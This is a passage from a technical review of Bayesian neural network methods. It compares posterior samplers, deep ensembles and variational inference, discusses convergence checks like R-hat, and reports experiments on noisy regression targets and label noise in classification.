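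Izmailov and colleagues ran each SGLD chain for 10,000 epochs with batches of 80 images. This is 20 times the training of one network, but about 1/2,000 of the compute used for one of their HMC chains.

### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

Sampling can also start from networks already fitted by ordinary training. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) trains a deep ensemble and then runs a separate chain from each network. The modeller supplies the prior, the noise model and the number of networks, and the method tunes most of its other settings itself.

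The sampler moves the weights at constant speed in a direction u, a vector of length 1:

dw = u dt,

du = (I − uuᵀ)[∇log p(w|D) dt/(d − 1) + η dZ].

Here d is the number of weights, dZ is random noise and η controls its strength. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the components of the gradient and the noise along u, so they can change the direction of motion but not its speed. If these equations were solved exactly, the chain's long-run distribution would be the posterior. In practice, each update moves w and u over a short time step and uses two full-data gradients.

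Each chain takes 50,000 tuning steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, and the modeller keeps every tenth or hundredth sampling step. The long tuning phase is necessary because a trained network lies near a peak of the posterior density, while most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions is highest at zero, but almost every sample lies about 100 units away.

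Sommer and colleagues omit the accept-or-reject test and tune the step size to keep the energy error small. With more weights, the energy error of a step grows and the acceptance probability falls, so a sampler that used the test would have to take smaller steps. Sommer and colleagues accept the remaining bias because they expect it to matter less than a poor starting point or too few samples.

Another possible bias comes from weighting every chain equally. As in a deep ensemble, the trained networks need not fall into regions of good fit in proportion to posterior probability. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, and one chain starts in each. If neither chain crosses over, the average weights the two regions equally. Compared with a deep ensemble, however, the chains do add the variation within each region.

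Each chain computes 120,000 full-data gradients. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory length, used about 1.1 million in the same experiments. Sommer and colleagues report a total running time about twice that of a deep ensemble, but their timings on six regression data sets range from about two to five times. The ratio was highest on the task where training was quickest.

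#### The small-batch version

Full-data gradients are still too slow to compute for large data sets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used batch gradients instead and left out the added noise η dZ, because the gradient noise can take its place. They proved that, in the limit of very small steps, the posterior remains the long-run distribution if the gradient noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. If its strength varies by direction, the chain converges to a different distribution.

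Gradient noise in real networks is usually uneven. The 2026 paper measured the resulting bias on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with known variances. The standardised squared bias, which is zero for a perfect sampler, was 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with uneven noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise lowered the bias under uneven noise to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD.

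In larger networks, the chains also became unstable and diverged. The sampler therefore tracks the energy error at every step and cancels any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent errors. It also adjusts the step size by 2% when the error is unusually large or small. The cancellation rule stops chains from diverging but, unlike HMC's accept-or-reject step, does not make their long-run distribution match the posterior. The rescaling ignores correlations between the gradient errors of different weights, and the paper acknowledges that some bias remains. But each step needs only a small batch, and the method ran on an image network with 22 million weights.

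### Ensembles with deliberate perturbations

A modeller can also draw samples by optimisation. Randomised maximum a posteriori (MAP) sampling, named after the weights with the highest posterior density, trains each network with different random changes to the targets, the centre of the prior, or both. These changes are separate from any errors already in the targets, and their size must be based on the assumed noise and prior.

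The chemist's problem shows why this works in the linear-Gaussian case. The unknown θ has an N(0,1) prior, and one measurement y has N(0,1) noise. To draw a sample, add a fresh N(0,1) error e to y, replace the prior's centre of 0 with an N(0,1) draw θ₀, and minimise

(y + e − θ)² + (θ₀ − θ)².

The solution is θ = (y + e + θ₀)/2. Over many draws of e and θ₀, θ has mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which exactly matches the posterior. The same method also samples exactly from the posterior of any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

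It is no longer exact for a neural network, because perturbed targets affect nonlinear weights in complicated ways. Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018), in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, therefore leave the targets alone and perturb only the prior centres. Each network minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the distance between its weights and its own random centre θ₀. In the linear-Gaussian case this is also exact if the centres have covariance

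Σ_prior + Σ_prior² Σ_like⁻¹,

where Σ_like is the covariance that the likelihood alone would give the weights. Nobody can easily calculate Σ_like for a neural network, so Pearce and colleagues drop the second term and draw the centres from the prior. They argue that the missing term shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider.

Drawing the centres from the prior requires the prior to dominate the posterior of the weights, and it can fail badly when the data are informative. With four measurements in the chemist's example, it gives a posterior variance of 1/25 when the correct value is 1/5. In a small regression test with 100 hidden units, ensembles of ten networks came close to HMC but tended to overstate the variance. They captured uncertainty between clusters of data better than mean-field variational inference. The method takes about as much computation as a deep ensemble of the same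 size.

### Mean-field variational inference

Many papers use the name "Bayesian neural network" for a network fitted by mean-field variational inference, which does not sample the posterior. This method approximates the posterior with a distribution q, in which each weight has an independent normal distribution. An optimiser adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. The modeller then draws sets of weights from q and averages their predictions.

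Drawing more samples from q does not remove the error, because q has the wrong shape. Suppose two weights have posterior variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 0.19. A prediction equal to the sum of the weights should have a variance of 3.8, but q gives 0.38. A prediction equal to their difference should have a variance of 0.2, but q also gives 0.38.

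In Yao and colleagues' regression problem, HMC intervals covered 86% of test targets, while mean-field intervals covered only 46%. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues measured the average total variation distance between each method's predicted class probabilities and those from HMC. It was 0.136 for mean-field inference, 0.115 for a deep ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, compared with 0.074 between one HMC chain and the other two. The mean-field run took only about 800 epochs, including training its starting network.

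A single normal distribution also cannot represent separate regions of good fit. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) showed that such regions can matter for predictions. They restricted the hidden weights to a finite list of candidates so that they could calculate the posterior average exactly. They constructed 1,000 candidates that fitted the training data equally well and found that some gave clearly different predictions for new inputs. An approximation around any one of them would understate the uncertainty. Fisher and Marzouk point out that this would still be true with a continuous prior, although other settings might then fill the gaps between these predictions.

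### R-hat

The theory behind a sampler describes its long-run behaviour, so the modeller has to judge whether a particular run was long enough. The most common check is R-hat, which compares several chains started from different points. It applies to one number at a time, such as a weight or the predicted probability that a photograph shows a dog.

Suppose there are M chains with n samples each. Let W be the average variance within a chain and A the variance of the M chain averages. The version that Izmailov and colleagues use first estimates the total variance as V = W(n − 1)/n + A and then calculates

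R-hat = ((M + 1)/M)(V/W) − (n − 1)/(Mn).

For M long chains, R-hat is close to 1 + ((M + 1)/M)(A/W), where A is the variance of the chain averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If all the chains sample the same distribution, A is near zero and R-hat is near 1. For example, three long chains with a within-chain variance of 1 and averages of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 have A = 0.09 and an R-hat of about 1.12.

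The threshold for R-hat depends on the convention used. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) describes R-hat as roughly the square root of a variance ratio, and notes that statisticians have tightened the usual limit from 1.1 to 1.01. On the square-root scale, the three chains in the example have an R-hat of about 1.04, which is below the old limit but above the new one.

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for the predicted class probabilities on test data. About 91% of the values were below a lenient limit of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and about 98% were on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Most individual weights also had low R-hat values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

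### The dispute over mixing

A chain mixes well if it moves freely through the whole distribution. Izmailov and colleagues argue that mixing matters mainly for predictions, because the posterior average is used to make them. They found no sign that their chains' predictions failed to mix, and with a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. They concede that no check can rule out an undiscovered region holding most of the posterior probability.

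Lucius Bushnaq disputes this in an online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and many weight settings can produce the same function. Bushnaq argues that simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, and so should receive far more posterior probability. Chains could agree in their predictions and still spend too little time in the large regions that hold the simple functions. Bushnaq takes the poor R-hat values of some weights as evidence that this happened, and suggests that the chains jumped between regions too readily and oversampled the small ones.

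One premise of the post, that the HMC ensembles generalised worse than ordinary training, is wrong. The paper reports that HMC did better on clean test sets and worse only on corrupted images, where its average accuracy was 70.9% against 71.0% for a single network. The single network had a clearer lead at high levels of corruption. The results on clean data therefore give no reason to suspect the sampler.

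The suggested mechanism is also doubtful. Because of the accept-or-reject step, an HMC chain that moves freely between regions visits each in proportion to its probability. The more likely failure is that each chain moves too little and stays in one part of the posterior. Bushnaq's main point still holds after both corrections, because matching predictions do not prove that the chains have given each region the right weight.

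Large R-hat values for individual weights don't prove that sampling has failed. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's function. A layer with 50 hidden units has 50! equivalent orderings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Two chains can therefore make identical predictions with very different values for a given weight. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* avoids this problem by calculating R-hat for the log-likelihood and the log-prior, which these swaps don't change. For smaller networks, most of its R-hat values were within the 1.01 limit.

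*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) offers some support for checking a sampler by its predictions rather than its weights. On a synthetic regression problem, outputs mixed reasonably well and weights less well, but changes to the sampler that improved the mixing of the weights made no appreciable difference to the predictions. This evidence comes from one small problem, and every version of the sampler could have missed the same region of the posterior.

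*Connecting the Dots* (2024) proposes checking each chain separately, by splitting it into four parts and comparing them layer by layer, and by tracking how the chain's predictive score changes as samples accumulate. The paper argues that differences between chains should not count against a sampler, because the purpose of running several chains is to visit different regions. Checking chains separately suits methods such as microcanonical ensembles, but it does not show whether the chains have the right relative weights.

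### Starting a chain at equilibrium

A stricter check is possible when the modeller creates the data. In *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) draw a network's weights from the prior and use that network to generate noisy training targets. By the Nishimori identity, a chain that starts from those weights is at equilibrium from the first step. The modeller starts a second chain in the usual way and runs both until a measured quantity, such as test error, settles at the same value in each.

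Piccioli and colleagues tested convergence on a network with 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and 2,084 training examples. They used a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of variables at a time given all the others, and ran one chain from all-zero weights and another from the true weights. The first chain took about 100,000 steps to reach the same error on clean test targets as the second. R-hat, computed from the same two chains, suggested convergence after about 60,000 steps.

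Two chains from random starts both stopped improving at a test error of about 0.001 and never reached the lower error of the chain that started at the true weights. Their R-hat still fell close to 1 because they were stuck in similar places, as in the HMC experiments of Barbier and colleagues.

A further experiment used 72 synthetic data sets and a time limit of five and a half hours. The training targets were clean this time, but the posteriors assumed various noise levels. Smaller assumed noise made the posterior harder to sample, so fewer runs reached equilibrium with every sampler. When HMC succeeded, it took about 130 seconds on average, compared with 3,200 for the Gibbs sampler, but it succeeded about 20% less often.

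The check works only for synthetic targets, and passing it shows only that the measured quantity has converged. The sampler may still fail on real data, where the posterior can have a different shape. However, there is little reason to trust a sampler on a harder problem if it fails on an easy synthetic one.

### Calibration as evidence of good sampling

Researchers often support a new sampler by showing that its predictions are accurate and well calibrated. Yao and colleagues showed why this is weak evidence about how well it samples the posterior. They generated targets from a cubic curve with Gaussian noise and left a gap in the training inputs between −1 and 1. They compared HMC with probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation. Both gave the same average prediction, but the approximation was far more confident inside the gap.

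The approximation nevertheless had a better average log-likelihood on test data than HMC, −0.25 against −0.42. The prior allowed much more varied functions than the true curve, so the correct posterior was wide in the gap. HMC reproduced that width, which lowered its score, while the approximation's error in the posterior happened to suit the data.

Test scores depend on both the model and the sampling, so a poor sampler can score well if its errors offset those of the prior or the noise model, and perfect sampling can score badly if the model is unsuitable. The 2026 small-batch paper gives a similar warning about its main measure, the log-likelihood of test data. Judging the sampling itself requires comparing it with a trusted reference or using data for which the model is known to be correct.

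### The 2026 case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who both helped develop the microcanonical ensembles, argue in *Position* that posterior sampling is now practical for many neural networks. Their central claim is that sampling each chain from a good starting point takes about as long as the optimisation that found that point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They recommend focusing on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, and on small trainable parts of larger models.

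Many chains have to explore the posterior in parallel from optimised starting points, because a single chain does this too slowly in a large network. Small-batch samplers remain sensitive to step size, batch size and noise level. Sommer and Rügamer call for large studies of how to set these, better software, and a convergence check designed for neural networks. In their view, modellers learn little from checks on individual weights, and checks on predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

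They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation, so sampling in practice is also an approximation. They argue that it is a more flexible approximation than a single normal distribution and often predicts better. This is a reasonable case for using these methods, but a low running time does not show that the samples follow the posterior.

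The comparison of running times also leaves out prediction. Ten chains with 1,000 samples each require 10,000 network evaluations for every new input, while a deep ensemble of ten networks requires 10. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They propose storing most of the samples and later compressing them into a smaller set, but they present this compression as a research priority.

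## Regression experiments with noisy numerical targets

In molecular simulation, target noise can come from coarse-graining. Simulating every atom in a liquid is slow, so chemists often group atoms into larger particles. In a coarse-grained model of water, one particle represents a whole molecule. Many arrangements of the atoms match the same particle positions but give different forces. A network that receives only the particle positions can at best learn the average force, and the scatter around this average is noise in its training targets.

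Thaler and colleagues used such forces to compare posterior sampling with a deep ensemble. They assumed Gaussian noise with the same unknown standard deviation σ at every input, and the sampler draws σ together with the weights. In the Gaussian log-likelihood, a larger σ reduces the penalty on each misfit but increases the log σ penalty. For fixed weights, the likelihood is highest when σ² equals the mean squared error on the training forces. The learned σ therefore includes errors from a poor fit as well as real scatter in the forces.

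### One chain, several chains and the reference sampler

Thaler and colleagues first used a problem small enough to run the No-U-Turn Sampler as the reference. They trained a network with 64 hidden units to predict the energy of a pair of atoms from the distance between them. The true curve was the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for this energy. The 100 training targets contained no noise and came from a narrow range of distances.

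The sampler that needed less computation was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight. Each sampling method kept 100 posterior samples in total, and the deep ensemble had ten networks. The errors below are for new points within the training range and are given as fractions of the depth of the energy minimum.

| Method | Random starts | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD, one chain | 1 | 0.011 |
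| No-U-Turn Sampler | 10 | 0.014 |
| SGLD, ten chains | 10 | 0.023 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.025 |

The single SGLD chain had the lowest error inside the training range but was highly overconfident outside it. All its samples came from one region of good fit, so they extrapolated in much the same way. The methods with ten random starts included networks that extrapolated differently, and their intervals contained the true curve over a wide range of distances from the training range. Compared with the reference, the deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow at short distances, and those of ten-chain SGLD were too wide at medium distances.

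A single chain of the No-U-Turn Sampler also stayed in one region, so a better sampler did not solve the single-chain problem. For all three algorithms, predicted uncertainty tended to match actual error more closely as the number of random starts grew.

The benefit of extra chains depends on the problem. In a regression experiment in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC chains from random starts did not considerably improve error or interval coverage over a single chain. Either one chain had already captured the posterior variation that mattered for these measures, or all ten had missed the same regions.

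The assumed noise level also affected the intervals. The samplers estimated σ at about 0.001, close to the true value of zero. When Thaler and colleagues fixed σ at 0.05 instead, a single chain of the No-U-Turn Sampler gave wide intervals outside the training range, but its error inside the range was 0.044 because the larger σ made poorly fitting networks plausible. Setting the noise level too high can therefore hide a sampler's failure to explore while making its predictions less accurate.

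### Noisy forces in water

The water experiment used 100 snapshots of a box of 1,000 molecules, 80 of them for training. The model was a graph network that calculates forces from the distances and angles between neighbouring particles. Thaler and colleagues compared a deep ensemble of eight networks with one SGLD chain and with eight chains. They left out one of the eight chains because it gave poor results. Each sampling method supplied 40 sets of weights.

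They repeated the comparison with alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a test case, for which they had 500,000 snapshots. The test forces were noisy in both experiments. The table gives errors in kJ/(mol nm).

| Method | Water | Alanine dipeptide |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD, one chain | 137.2 | 414.12 |
| SGLD, several chains | 136.6 | 414.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 135.8 | 413.84 |
| Noise level σ learned by one chain | 136.6 | 414.69 |

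Noise accounts for nearly all of these errors, so a small gap between two methods can reflect a larger difference in how well they learned the average force. For water, the squared errors of the single chain and the deep ensemble differ by 137.2² − 135.8² = 382. If the ensemble's error against the average force were 20, the single chain's would be √(400 + 382) = 28, or 40% higher. The actual errors against the average force are unknown because the exact noise level is unknown.

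Simulations run with the trained networks were a cleaner test, since a long simulation averages out the noise. Thaler and colleagues compared the angles between neighbouring water molecules with those in an all-atom simulation. At the training temperature of 298 K, the deep ensemble was slightly more accurate than SGLD, and its interval of two standard deviations covered the reference. Both SGLD versions were overconfident. In the version with several chains, this was mainly because the average prediction was less accurate, rather than because the spread was smaller.

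At 260 K, a temperature absent from the training data, the average predictions of all three methods were off by similar amounts. The single chain was again highly overconfident. Several chains and the deep ensemble both gave accurate intervals, and the ensemble's were slightly better.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that sampling with several chains and a deep ensemble perform comparably. The ensemble needed less tuning and much less training. Each of its networks trained on the water data for 100 epochs, while each SGLD chain ran for 10,000, of which 8,000 were burn-in. The comparison slightly favoured the ensemble, because the researchers chose each network's weights by their error on validation data, which the samplers did not use.

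For these noisy-force results, Thaler and colleagues sampled from a posterior whose density was raised to the power 1/T, where T is the posterior temperature. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has T = 1, but they used 0.01 for water and 0.05 for alanine dipeptide. In a Gaussian posterior, T = 0.01 makes every standard deviation ten times smaller, which may have contributed to the overconfidence.

At T = 1, a single chain needed 1,000 boxes of water to produce accurate models. With 300 it was highly inaccurate, and with 100 or fewer its simulations became unstable. At T = 0.01, 30 boxes were enough. The deep ensemble was more accurate than the chain at either temperature for every data size compared. The study therefore gives no evidence that the correct posterior average is more accurate than a deep ensemble on noisy forces, but a poorly converged sampler could also explain the result at T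 = 1.

### Errors that neither method captured

For alanine dipeptide, Thaler and colleagues compared the molecule's simulated shapes with those from a reference all-atom simulation. After they removed simulations stuck in physically impossible states, the intervals from both the deep ensemble and SGLD were too narrow to account for the difference from the reference. With the stuck simulations included, the intervals from the deep ensemble and from several SGLD chains mostly covered the reference, but only because some of their networks were badly wrong.

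The network was flexible enough to give the right answer. Another training method, which matches the distribution of shapes rather than the forces, had produced accurate results with the same data. But the force-based posterior gave the weights from that method a probability density e²⁵⁸⁷² times lower than it gave the weights of a sampled network, so even a perfect sampler would never select them. Using ten times more data did not noticeably reduce the difference from the reference.

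Thaler and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to systematic causes, although they did not separate the possible mechanisms. One possibility is that the weights that best predict forces may not best predict shapes. Both the sampler and the deep ensemble fit their networks to the forces, so those networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

A test with water showed a similar failure more directly. The researchers removed temperature from a deep ensemble's inputs and used it to predict the density of water at various temperatures. Its uncertainty barely increased away from the training temperature, and its predictions became overconfident. With temperature as an input, the intervals widened and included the reference density.

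### Known noise in the training labels

The data in the molecular experiments were already noisy, whereas Anteneh (2026), in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, added a known amount of noise. In this simulated experiment, a laser drives a two-level atom, and a detector records the times between the photons it emits. A network uses 48 of these intervals to estimate the detuning, the difference between the atom's natural frequency and the laser's.

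Anteneh used 40,000 simulated records for training and validation and added Gaussian noise to the training labels. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.52 in units of the atom's decay rate, and the true detunings in the test set ranged from 0 to 2.1 in the same units. The baseline was one network with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 30 units, and the ensemble had ten networks with the same hidden layers.

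The ensemble had a lower error than the single network at most detunings, and its estimates generally had a lower variance. Anteneh counts a method as robust if its error is below the label noise of 0.52. The ensemble met this criterion, as a single network had in an earlier study. Averaging therefore helped with noisy labels, but one network could already estimate the detuning more precisely than the labels it was trained on.

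Anteneh trained each network in this ensemble independently from a random start, so the networks are not posterior samples. The paper also compares the ensemble's output with a Bayesian posterior, but that posterior is for the detuning given the photon times, calculated from a known formula, and not for the network's weights.

The single network minimised a measure of prediction error, while each ensemble member predicted a mean and a variance and minimised the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The different losses may also account for part of the gain. The experiment used only one level of label noise, so it does not show whether the gain grows with the noise.

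Anteneh does not report calibration for the networks trained on noisy labels. Their intervals would probably be too wide for the true detuning, because each network learns a variance that includes the label noise. For example, if the true detuning had a standard deviation of 0.30 given the photon times, the noisy labels would have a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.52²) = 0.60. A network that learned this value exactly would give intervals twice as wide as necessary. Posterior sampling with the same noise model would have the same problem unless the modeller subtracted the known label noise.

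### How intervals respond to noise

The spread of a deep ensemble comes from its random initial weights, so it need not grow with the noise. Linear regression is an extreme case, because ten models that minimise the squared error on the same data all reach the same weights from any starting point, and their spread is zero at every noise level. The Bayesian posterior does widen with the noise. With a flat prior and n measurements at x = 1, the posterior standard deviation of the slope is σ/√n, which doubles when the noise standard deviation σ doubles.

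*Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) found similar behaviour in physics-informed networks, which learn from data and from a penalty for violating a known equation. On a one-dimensional problem, the uncertainty from an ensemble of 20 independently trained networks did not appear to respond to noise. The uncertainty from a network sampled with HMC was only weakly related to the noise, and the ensemble was better calibrated than this network outside the range of the data.

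*Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) measured interval coverage on two equations, comparing 10,000 posterior samples from the No-U-Turn Sampler with a deep ensemble. The sampled intervals tended to be too wide, and the ensemble's were much too narrow. Sampling took 70 and 100 minutes for the two problems, while the ensemble took 4,500 and 4,000. Sampling is usually slower than an ensemble, but it can be faster when the network is small and each ensemble member needs long training.

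*Thermal Conductivity Estimation of Thermoelectric Materials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a Bayesian physics-informed network with an ordinary one at different noise levels. The Bayesian network was more robust at high noise. Its intervals widened as the noise and error increased, but within a single case they did not always cover the places where the error was largest.

Learning the noise variance can matter more than the choice between sampling and independent training. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested two ensembles of five independently trained networks on satellite estimates of forest biomass. The first estimated uncertainty only from the disagreement between networks, and its one-standard-deviation intervals covered 41.8% of test values. In the second, each network also predicted a noise variance, and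 coverage rose to 71.4%, close to the 68% expected for Gaussian errors.

The second ensemble still made too many errors that were large relative to its predicted standard deviations. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation should give values with a standard deviation of 1, but these values had a standard deviation of 10.26 for the first ensemble and 1.76 for the second. Measuring coverage at only one level would have missed most of the remaining miscalibration.

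Averaging can also improve coverage when each network already predicts its own interval. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) reports the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for deep ensembles on four data sets about the behaviour of sand under load. The median coverage of single networks was 51%, 67%, 53% and 94%, while the pooled predictions covered 96%, 95%, 87% and 100%. Pooling greatly improved coverage where single networks were overconfident, but made the intervals too wide on the fourth data set. The networks were trained independently, so the results show a benefit of averaging but not of posterior sampling.

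### Benchmark data with natural noise

Public benchmark data allow a more direct comparison between sampling and independent training. Sommer and colleagues tested their microcanonical ensembles on six regression data sets, using a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The network predicts both a mean and a noise variance, so the assumed noise can vary with the input. The deep ensemble had 12 networks. A sampling chain started from each network and supplied 1,000 samples.

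The table gives averages over three splits of the data, with the deep ensemble first and the posterior average second. Calibration error here is the root-mean-square difference between nominal and observed coverage of the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals. The last column gives the time to train the ensemble and the additional time for sampling.

| Data set (examples) | Root-mean-square error | Log-likelihood | Calibration error | Minutes |
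|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 0.081 / 0.033 | 1.623 / 2.859 | 0.253 / 0.133 | 0.16 + 0.64 |
| Energy (768) | 0.120 / 0.034 | 1.227 / 2.300 | 0.215 / 0.061 | 0.39 + 0.75 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 0.304 / 0.250 | −0.072 / 0.336 | 0.066 / 0.068 | 0.33 + 0.77 |
| Airfoil (1,503) | 0.309 / 0.206 | 0.024 / 0.612 | 0.077 / 0.086 | 0.62 + 0.84 |
| Bikesharing (17,379) | 0.251 / 0.236 | 0.390 / 0.645 | 0.125 / 0.081 | 5.67 + 5.40 |
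| Protein (45,730) | 0.742 / 0.702 | −1.024 / −0.750 | 0.054 / 0.057 | 12.37 + 19.50 |

Sampling lowered the error and raised the log-likelihood on every data set. It clearly improved calibration on yacht, energy and bikesharing. On the other three data sets, the deep ensemble was slightly better calibrated, but by less than the variation between splits. Much of sampling's log-likelihood gain there probably came from more accurate means or better-placed variances rather than better overall coverage.

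All of these data sets, including their test targets, contain an unknown amount of natural noise. On the protein data, sampling reduced the error against the noisy test targets by 5%, but if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.65, the reduction against clean values would be 26%.

Comparing the rows does not show how the gain depends on noise either. The improvement was largest on yacht and energy, where the posterior average's test error of about 0.03 means the targets can contain little noise. But these are also the two smallest data sets, and the functions and inputs differ between data sets. To isolate the effect of noise, an experiment would have to add known amounts of it to the same training targets and test against the same clean values.

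### More networks or more samples

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four of the data sets, with three hidden layers of 16 units. This time the network predicted only the mean. The deep ensemble consisted of ten independently trained networks, and each sampling chain supplied 1,000 samples.

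| Data set | Error, deep ensemble | Error, sampled | Log-likelihood, deep ensemble | Log-likelihood, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.269 | 0.184 | −0.293 | 0.016 |
| Bikesharing | 0.253 | 0.262 | −0.223 | −0.060 |
| Concrete | 0.297 | 0.270 | −0.510 | 0.042 |
| Energy | 0.050 | 0.041 | 1.561 | 1.947 |

On bikesharing, sampling gave a slightly higher error than the ensemble but a better log-likelihood. That advantage may come only from the width of the intervals. A Gaussian prediction with the ensemble's error of 0.253 and a constant standard deviation equal to that error would have a log-likelihood of about −0.04, slightly better than the sampled average. Simply adjusting the ensemble's noise variance might therefore have been enough to match sampling's log-likelihood.

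The study also reports much lower log-likelihoods for mean-field variational inference and for a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a trained network's last-layer weights. These scores are weak evidence of how well either method approximates the posterior, because both methods' predictive intervals seem to have been far too wide, which lowered the scores regardless of how accurate the average predictions were. The Laplace scores, from −1.05 to −1.13, are almost exactly what a constant predictive standard deviation of 1.1 would give, although the method's errors were only 0.07 to 0.48. The mean-field scores match a standard deviation of about 1.

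Kobialka and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computing time. On the airfoil data, running one sampling chain took 12.22 times as long as training one network, so they compared ten chains with 125 independently trained networks. The sampled average had an error of 0.142, against 0.287 for the larger deep ensemble, and a log-likelihood of 0.766, against 0.029. Extra computing time therefore does not explain the advantage of sampling on this data set.

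Adding more networks did not close the gap on bikesharing either. With a larger network that also predicted the noise variance, 1,000 sampling chains had an error of 0.226, and 1,000 independently trained networks had an error of 0.251. The log-likelihood levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. The (1 + 1/s) rule for correct models predicts similar diminishing returns.

Both studies started their chains from the networks in the deep ensemble, so sampling must have moved to weights that predicted better, added useful variation around them, or both. Better training might achieve part of the same gain. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) compares a Bayesian network that adds up functions of small groups of inputs with a deep ensemble tuned over its size, architecture, learning rate, training time and weight decay. The Bayesian network had a lower error on abalone (2.05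 against 2.12) and Boston house prices (3.65 against 3.92), but a higher one on car fuel consumption (2.39 against 2.26). The ensemble had the better log-likelihood on abalone, and the Bayesian network had the better one on the other two datasets. This is a weak test of posterior averaging because the architectures differ, but the tuned ensemble was a much closer competitor than the ensembles in the microcanonical experiments.

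## Classification experiments with wrong labels

A classifier trained on wrong labels learns the distribution of recorded labels, not of true ones. Suppose there are ten classes, and every photograph clearly belongs to one of them. A faulty program picks 40% of the training labels at random and replaces each with a class drawn uniformly from all ten. On average, one redrawn label in ten is correct, so a photograph has its correct label with probability 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 and each wrong label with probability 0.04.

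With the usual likelihood and enough data, the posterior average gives the true class a probability of about 0.64. It always predicts the true class, but its ECE is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 on clean labels and zero on noisy ones.

Researchers make three claims for Bayesian averaging with wrong labels: it classifies more examples correctly, its probabilities are better calibrated, and its uncertainty shows which classes contain the wrong labels. Each claim needs its own evidence. The classifier in the example has perfect accuracy but poor calibration on clean labels, and its uncertainty could not show that one class has more wrong labels than another because the errors affect all ten equally.

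### Correcting for known label errors

A modeller who knows how the errors arise can include them in the likelihood. In the ten-class example, the transition matrix T has 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.04 everywhere else. If the vector g contains the probabilities of a photograph's true class, the probabilities of its recorded label are Tᵀg. For example, if a blurred photograph shows a dog with probability 0.7 and a wolf with probability 0.3, its recorded label is "dog" with probability 0.46, "wolf" with probability 0.22 and each other class with probability 0.04.

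To correct for the errors, the modeller multiplies the network's output by Tᵀ and computes the cross-entropy from the result. The output itself then estimates the true probabilities. With this matrix, the correction amounts to subtracting 0.04 and dividing by 0.6, which turns 0.64 into 1 and 0.46 into 0.7.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, proved that a perfect fit has an ECE of zero on clean labels with this correction but not without it. The correction improves accuracy only on inputs where label errors change the most likely class. Uniform noise at this level never changes it, but one-sided errors can. Suppose an image has a 0.6 probability of showing a wolf and 0.4 of showing a dog, and annotators label 30% of wolves as dogs but no dogs as wolves. The label is then "dog" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, so an uncorrected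 classifier chooses "dog" even though a wolf is more likely.

These results assume unlimited data. When Feng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the exact matrix, test accuracy rose at first and then fell until the correction gave no benefit over ordinary training. They attribute the fall to memorisation. For a single label, the corrected loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to have produced that label, which under uniform noise is the recorded class. If the ten-class network memorised one label for every input, it would be right 64% of the time with a confidence of 1, so its ECE would again be 0.36, this time from overconfidence.

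A posterior average with the same corrected likelihood can avoid this overconfidence. Suppose all ten classes are equally likely beforehand, and the training data contain one label, "dog", for a certain kind of photograph. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this kind of photograph shows a dog is 0.64/(0.64 + 9 × 0.04) = 0.64. The posterior average makes the same prediction as the memorising network, so it is equally accurate, but its confidence matches its accuracy. A second "dog" label for the same kind of photograph raises the probability to 0.97, and a "wolf" label after that lowers it to 0.91.

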